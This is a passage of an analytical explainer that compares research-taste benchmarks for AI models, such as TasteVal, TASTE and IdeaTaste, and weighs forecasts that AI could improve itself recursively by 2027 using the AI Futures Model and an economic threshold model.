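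The models also seem to value different things from the researchers. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which of two proposals was more novel, their answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51). But the models hardly used novelty when choosing between proposals themselves. They mostly picked the one they considered more important, and their judgements of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models might have scored higher by picking the proposal they judged more novel.

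Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but about half would if they were all guessing. A score would have to be below about 40% to be clearly worse than guessing. That would suggest the model was following some rule that the researchers reject, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the 18 pairs.

### The two benchmarks compared

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Proposes experiments one at a time and interprets the reports | Picks the better of two written proposals |
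| Subject matter | Eight machine-learning problems like those at leading AI companies | AI safety research |
| What counts as correct | A measured test score | The preference of one confident researcher |
| Human comparison | The best of about three experts per task, each working alone | Other researchers from the same group of ten, after discussion |
| Unit of score | GPU time relative to the experts | Percentage of pairs |
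| Outcome | Claude Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | Fable 5 gets 60%, people an estimated 77% |

The last row compares different models, because Fable 5 has no TasteVal score and Baig and colleagues published TASTE before testing Opus 5.5. But at least six models have taken both tests:

| Model | TasteVal compute multiplier | TASTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |
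| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 51% |

Opus 5.0 is more than ten times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on TasteVal, yet it scored 3 points lower on TASTE. TASTE has too few pairs to reliably detect a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected a rise from 54% to the human level of 77%. Whatever made Anthropic's models so much better at TasteVal in those eight months did not improve their predictions of what safety researchers like by nearly as much.

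### Why a model can win at one and lose at the other

The most obvious explanation is that models in TasteVal can correct their guesses by running experiments, whereas in TASTE the first guess is final. If Ana, in the nine-language task, wrongly expects repeated Zulu pages to do harm, she learns otherwise from a two-hour experiment that uses a twentieth of her budget. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments in a run, so it has room for quite a few bad guesses.

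Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and some evidence suggests it may be incomplete. Bansal and colleagues had models predict the effect of changes to machine-learning code, also without trying them first, and Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. Models can apparently judge an idea in advance fairly well when the answer is a measured result. One way to learn more would be to ask models and experts which of two experiments from TasteVal runs scored higher.

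A second explanation is that the models may sometimes be right and the researchers wrong. A model loses the point when it disagrees with the labelling researcher, even if the proposal it preferred would have led to better research. This explanation is also untested, because nobody has carried out the proposals. The researchers judged them as projects for two fellows over four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month for each fellow. Computing could therefore cost up to $120,000 per proposal, or $6 million for all 50, excluding pay. Researchers might well also disagree about which of two finished projects had taught us more about AI safety.

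The subject could also matter, since models may have learned less about what makes a safety project useful than about how to lower a loss. Training could make this worse, because the choice of a safety project is harder to score automatically. Both explanations are plausible but untested. A version of TASTE with proposals for ordinary machine-learning research would help test the first. If models did just as badly on it, safety research wouldn't be the problem. Testing the second would require comparing two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on problems with automatic scores.

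Baig and colleagues tested only one of these differences, effort, and only in part. A TasteVal run typically lasts two days and the Researcher can read papers on the web, whereas a TASTE answer takes at most a few minutes of reasoning about the text of two proposals. More reasoning helped Fable 5 by 12 points but made little difference for most of the other models. Nobody has reported how well a model does when it can spend an hour looking up related work, or argue about the proposals with a second model as the researchers did with each other.

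Finally, TasteVal's human comparison is more favourable to models than TASTE's. Its experts worked alone, through an unfamiliar interface and without help from AI, while TASTE's researchers had a colleague who could point out what they had misread. Since discussion improved agreement so much in TASTE, it might also have improved the experts' experiments in TasteVal. Nobody has tested this, though it would be easy to do with two experts per attempt.

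I would put most weight on the kind of answer each test rewards.

 Models judged ideas in advance in both TASTE and Bansal and colleagues' test, and did well only where an experiment had settled the answer.

### Tests that use later papers

Some benchmarks score models against what other researchers later do, rather than against expert opinion. This avoids having to run experiments, and it can provide some evidence of how well models choose problems, which TasteVal doesn't test.

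*TastyBench* tests models against citation data. Its creators collected 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, and narrowed them down to 38 on improved algorithms. They ranked these by how many citations per month each gained in its first 15 months. A model then read short summaries of the core ideas, without results, and chose between them two at a time. These choices produce a ranking of all 38, and the model's score is the correlation between that ranking and the citation ranking.

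For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal how well the idea worked. *TastyBench* treats this score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and concludes that the models it tested fall short, but it doesn't claim they are worse than people. Unlike TasteVal, a test like this can show whether a model recognises ideas that a field will take up. It is less able to show whether a model avoids bad ideas, because every paper in *TastyBench* had already attracted 20 citations.

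*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applies a similar standard to new ideas. According to *IdeaTaste*, this approach uses published papers to score individual ideas by their later impact. In principle, these scores can show whether a model produces ideas that later matter, while a TasteVal score only shows progress on a problem somebody else chose. But impact also depends on who publishes an idea and how well they carry it out, and an idea that nobody pursues has no impact to measure.

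*IdeaTaste* compares whole collections of proposals with the papers a field published in 2026. In each of four fields, such as code generation, a model typically writes 300 proposals under each set of instructions. A judge model then compares five parts of each idea: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rare matches count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part)

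In machine-learning systems, 28% of the papers share a problem with a similar paper, but only 4% share an approach, so a matching approach has a weight of about 4.6, compared with about 1.8 for a matching problem. The 2026 papers' matches with one another also set the human level. On average, the models reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, to check whether the unmatched proposals were good ideas that nobody else had. They weren't told which documents were which. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, they gave unmatched proposals 47 and unmatched papers 72. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker, not overlooked. However, the reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so they may have marked some down for that reason.

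Matching is also a questionable measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the largest number of human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers. If the benchmark measured taste well, you would expect models with more matches to get higher ratings.

*IdeaTaste* can still show what models work on when nobody gives them a problem and how much they repeat themselves, which TasteVal can't. Its models were weak on approaches, while TasteVal's leading models beat experts at finding an approach to a given problem. These results may not conflict, because *IdeaTaste* tested mostly smaller models, none of them among TasteVal's leaders, and they had to settle on an approach without trying it. Giving Opus 5.5 the problems from the 2026 papers, along with a GPU and a Coder, would show how much of the difference comes from being able to experiment.

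## What does TasteVal say about self-improving AI by 2027?

TasteVal makes it more plausible that AI will be able to build its own successors by the end of 2027, but the paper doesn't predict this. The date comes from Jack Clark, who cited TasteVal as one of two reasons for expecting self-improving AI sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two existing models of AI progress, and they describe the results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

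### What Clark predicted

Clark discussed TasteVal in issue 476 of *Import AI*, on October 12, 2026, and ended with the prediction that it is "more likely we'll see full RSI [recursive self-improvement] become possible in 2027". Clark had previously thought 2028 more likely.

Clark gives no probability. The wording could mean only that 2027 is now the most likely year, with a chance still well below 50%. In May, Clark put the chance of a system that can train a more powerful successor without human help at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, 2028 alone also had about a 30% chance. Moving a few percentage points from 2028 to 2027 would then have been enough to make 2027 the likelier year.

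The prediction is also about what becomes possible. A company with a model that can build its own successor could still decide to keep people in charge of the work.

Clark's argument is mainly about creativity, which Clark had earlier treated as a key variable for how soon AI could improve itself. At the beginning of 2026, Clark thought AI hadn't yet shown creativity in a major way. Benchmarks like TasteVal and AI's creative-seeming breakthroughs in mathematics have since changed Clark's mind.

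TasteVal is weaker evidence of creativity than the mathematics, because Jaffe and Sherburn looked for invented methods in the models' work and found none. It does show that models can choose experiments efficiently, which an AI building its successor would also have to do. The mathematical evidence is limited too, because a computer can check a proof, but there is no similar check on whether a new research direction is worth a year's work.

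Clark has since made broader claims on similar evidence. In a speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting on October 17, Clark said that the singularity had begun, citing results in mathematics, biology and robotics (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Clark used "singularity" to mean a period in which AI makes science advance too fast for people to keep up, which could happen without any AI building its own successor.

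Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5, the model that leads the benchmark. The newsletter names Opus 5.5 as the best model but doesn't mention who makes it, though most of its readers probably know. The TasteVal paper doesn't list Clark as a contributor or reviewer. His prediction is best read as the opinion of a well-informed insider with a stake in the subject.

### Can better taste speed itself up?

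Jaffe and Sherburn's first calculation uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress might speed up once AI does all the coding. One input is the number of points models must gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for their research taste to double. In Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, this is about 8 points. On TasteVal, a doubling has taken only 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 with 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

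| | About 8 ECI points per doubling | 4.6 ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 (mid-2030) | 2028.9 (late 2028) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, AI speeds up research by a growing factor, and better taste alone makes each doubling of that factor come sooner than the last. A model with better taste helps produce a better model, which has even better taste, but each further improvement is harder to find. Whether the singularity happens depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

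A modest change in how many ECI points it takes for taste to double can decide whether progress accelerates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory takes 12 months to raise its models' ECI by 4.6 points, and that each further 4.6 points requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, research speed doubles with each step, and the next three steps take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If taste doubles only every 8 points, it grows by a factor of about 1.49 per step, which almost exactly cancels the growing difficulty, so every step takes about 12 months.

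The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. Taste improves as fast per ECI point in real AI research as it does on TasteVal, even though leading companies use far more chips and run many experiments at once.
2. Taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the simulation runs.
3. The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
4. Kokotajlo's settings are right for everything else in the model.

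The second is doubtful because the trend covers less than ten months. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points. The third is also doubtful, since the studies of research questions and proposals found models weaker at some things TasteVal doesn't test.

As for the fourth, Kokotajlo's settings are not typical even among the people who built the model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post he co-wrote, describes him as the most bullish of the group. With another member's settings, the first column would probably have started below 51%.

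A more basic problem is that the 95% confidence interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes the value of about 8 that Kokotajlo was already using. The forecast rises from 51% to 88% if 4.6 is exactly right. Since the true figure could easily be higher or lower, the evidence supports a smaller change than the table suggests.

The calculation also doesn't give a date for full recursive self-improvement. A median of late 2028 for superintelligence is compatible with Clark's prediction, because AI might be able to build its successors well before it far surpasses people at everything.

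### Could progress keep itself going?

The second calculation is based on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from what Clark predicts because it doesn't require AI to work entirely without people.

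The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better algorithm lets a company train an equally capable AI model with half the compute. The company can instead use the same compute as before to train a better one, and the paper's estimates imply that each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points.

The better model then helps with research, but new ideas are getting harder to find. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. If so, research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency just to keep progress at a steady rate. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if 4.5 more ECI points at least double the research effort. The paper writes this as a threshold:

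threshold = 1 / (return to research × ECI points gained per e-fold rise in efficiency) = 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.154

An e-fold rise is growth by a factor of about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms. A model that scores one ECI point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive.

TasteVal roughly estimates the actual figure at 0.09 per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value would be further below the threshold.

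This estimate doesn't treat taste separately, so Jaffe and Sherburn add it. A doubling every 4.6 ECI points is a gain per point of:

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

That is almost the whole 0.154. But better taste only makes experiments more productive, so the gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on experiments. More capable models also make better AI researchers, and this second gain counts in proportion to what a company spends on running them. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the resulting condition in words. Written out, it is roughly:

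γ × (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share spent on experiments) > 0.154

Gamma (γ), the return to researcher quality, compares the benefit of smarter AI researchers with the benefit of having more of them. If γ is 0.21, for example, one more ECI point helps as much as running about 23% more AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

The table shows the left side of the condition for four ways of dividing the money. Progress sustains itself when that value is above 0.154.

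| Human researchers | AI researchers | Experiments | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.21 | γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.225 |
| None | 10% | 90% | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.166 |
| 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.175 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.150 |

In a laboratory with no human researchers, a γ of 0.21 is enough for almost any split. Jaffe and Sherburn emphasise this result, which holds for most of the estimated range.

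If people still receive a third of the money, progress can sustain itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30% of the total. This is because, in this model, a salary doesn't buy more research when AI improves, so the gains apply to only two thirds of the spending.

A third is a realistic share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The share may have fallen since, but no leading company is known to operate without human researchers. The calculation therefore describes what might happen after a company automates its research, and is of little use in predicting whether one will do so by 2027.

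Jaffe and Sherburn make three assumptions of their own. As in the first calculation, they assume that taste improves as fast in real research as on TasteVal. They also assume full automation, meaning that AI directs every experiment and none of the money goes to people. Finally, they assume that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. This is questionable, because a smarter AI researcher is useful partly for picking better experiments. If γ already reflects some of that, the formula counts the same gain twice.

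TasteVal's calculation also assumes, like the original model, that companies divide their spending efficiently, so the share spent on something reflects how much it contributes to research. Another assumption from that model is that an improvement in algorithms helps as much as the same proportional increase in training compute. The calculation also leaves out that better AI could bring in more revenue, which would pay for more chips.

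The threshold is itself uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.07, so the current 0.09 would already be enough. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth raises it to about 0.18. In a July note (METR, 2026), METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

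Even a laboratory that passed the threshold might not stay above it. TasteVal warns of growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until there is little left to improve in that part. For instance, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better taste can at most double its speed. Such a spurt is a real possibility because the gains in TasteVal have come from known methods.

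### How far apart are the projections for 2027?

Extending TasteVal's trends to the end of 2027 gives very different results for its two scores. The table starts from Opus 5.5 and adds 15 months of growth. The ranges include only uncertainty in the doubling time.

| Trend | Opus 5.5 | End of 2027 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, doubling every 3.0 months | 2.3 | about 74 | 18 to about 1,000 |
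| Compute multiplier at its pace before December 2025, doubling every 14.0 months | 2.3 | about 4.8 | 2.8 to 11 |
| Performance multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months | 1.14 | about 2.3 | 1.6 to 3.9 |

Taken literally, a compute multiplier of 74 means that the Researcher needs about half an hour to match a result that took the experts 40 GPU hours. This is impossible on many tasks. If one training run takes two hours, as in Ana and Ben's example, even a perfect Researcher needs two hours to produce its first model, so it can be at most 20 times as efficient as the experts. The chain of references would allow a higher published score, but it would no longer have this literal meaning.

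The performance multiplier may hit a limit too. With the invented losses used earlier, 5.0 for the naive baseline and 4.0 for the best expert, a score of 2.3 would require a loss of 2.7. A model with 33.5 million parameters might never reach a loss that low, whatever text it trained on.

Both scores could continue on their current trends for a while, since a small gain in the final result can be worth many GPU hours. Which score matters more for self-improving AI depends on what limits a laboratory's progress. If the laboratory has many promising improvements to try, efficiency matters more, because it can use the GPU time saved on one improvement for the next. If it is stuck on a problem that known methods can't solve, reaching the same result sooner doesn't help much, and the slower trend is the better guide.

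### What has happened since October?

The strongest new evidence for self-improving AI by 2027 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

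On November 10, they said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

They name METR's report as the most important single reason for the change. They also tried several ways of extending recent trends:

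| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that researchers report | Mid-2028 |

Their summary of the research-taste method refers to the overall pace of AI progress and doesn't mention TasteVal, so the method seems to reach a similar date in a different way. But the four methods aren't independent. At least two rely on data about Anthropic, and if Anthropic is unusual or METR's estimate is too high, several of these dates would be too early. The dates also span more than a year, and the last falls outside 2027.

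Anthropic has its own evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a comparison that Clark co-wrote found that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The increase supports the direction of TasteVal's trend, but a percentage of decisions can't confirm a three-month doubling time.

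TasteVal only partly answers the sceptical case in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply to Clark's May forecast. The reply puts the chance of self-improvement without any human help by 2028 at less than 10%, but says it could happen by 2036. It predicts that people will still have to step in at bottlenecks, which may move every few months as AI removes the old ones.

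TasteVal is evidence that one such bottleneck, designing experiments for a well-defined problem, is disappearing. It doesn't test whether a model can choose the problem, manage a training run on thousands of chips, or notice that a whole line of research has stopped being useful. If any of these still requires people at the end of 2027, Clark's prediction will be wrong, even if AI has made research several times faster.
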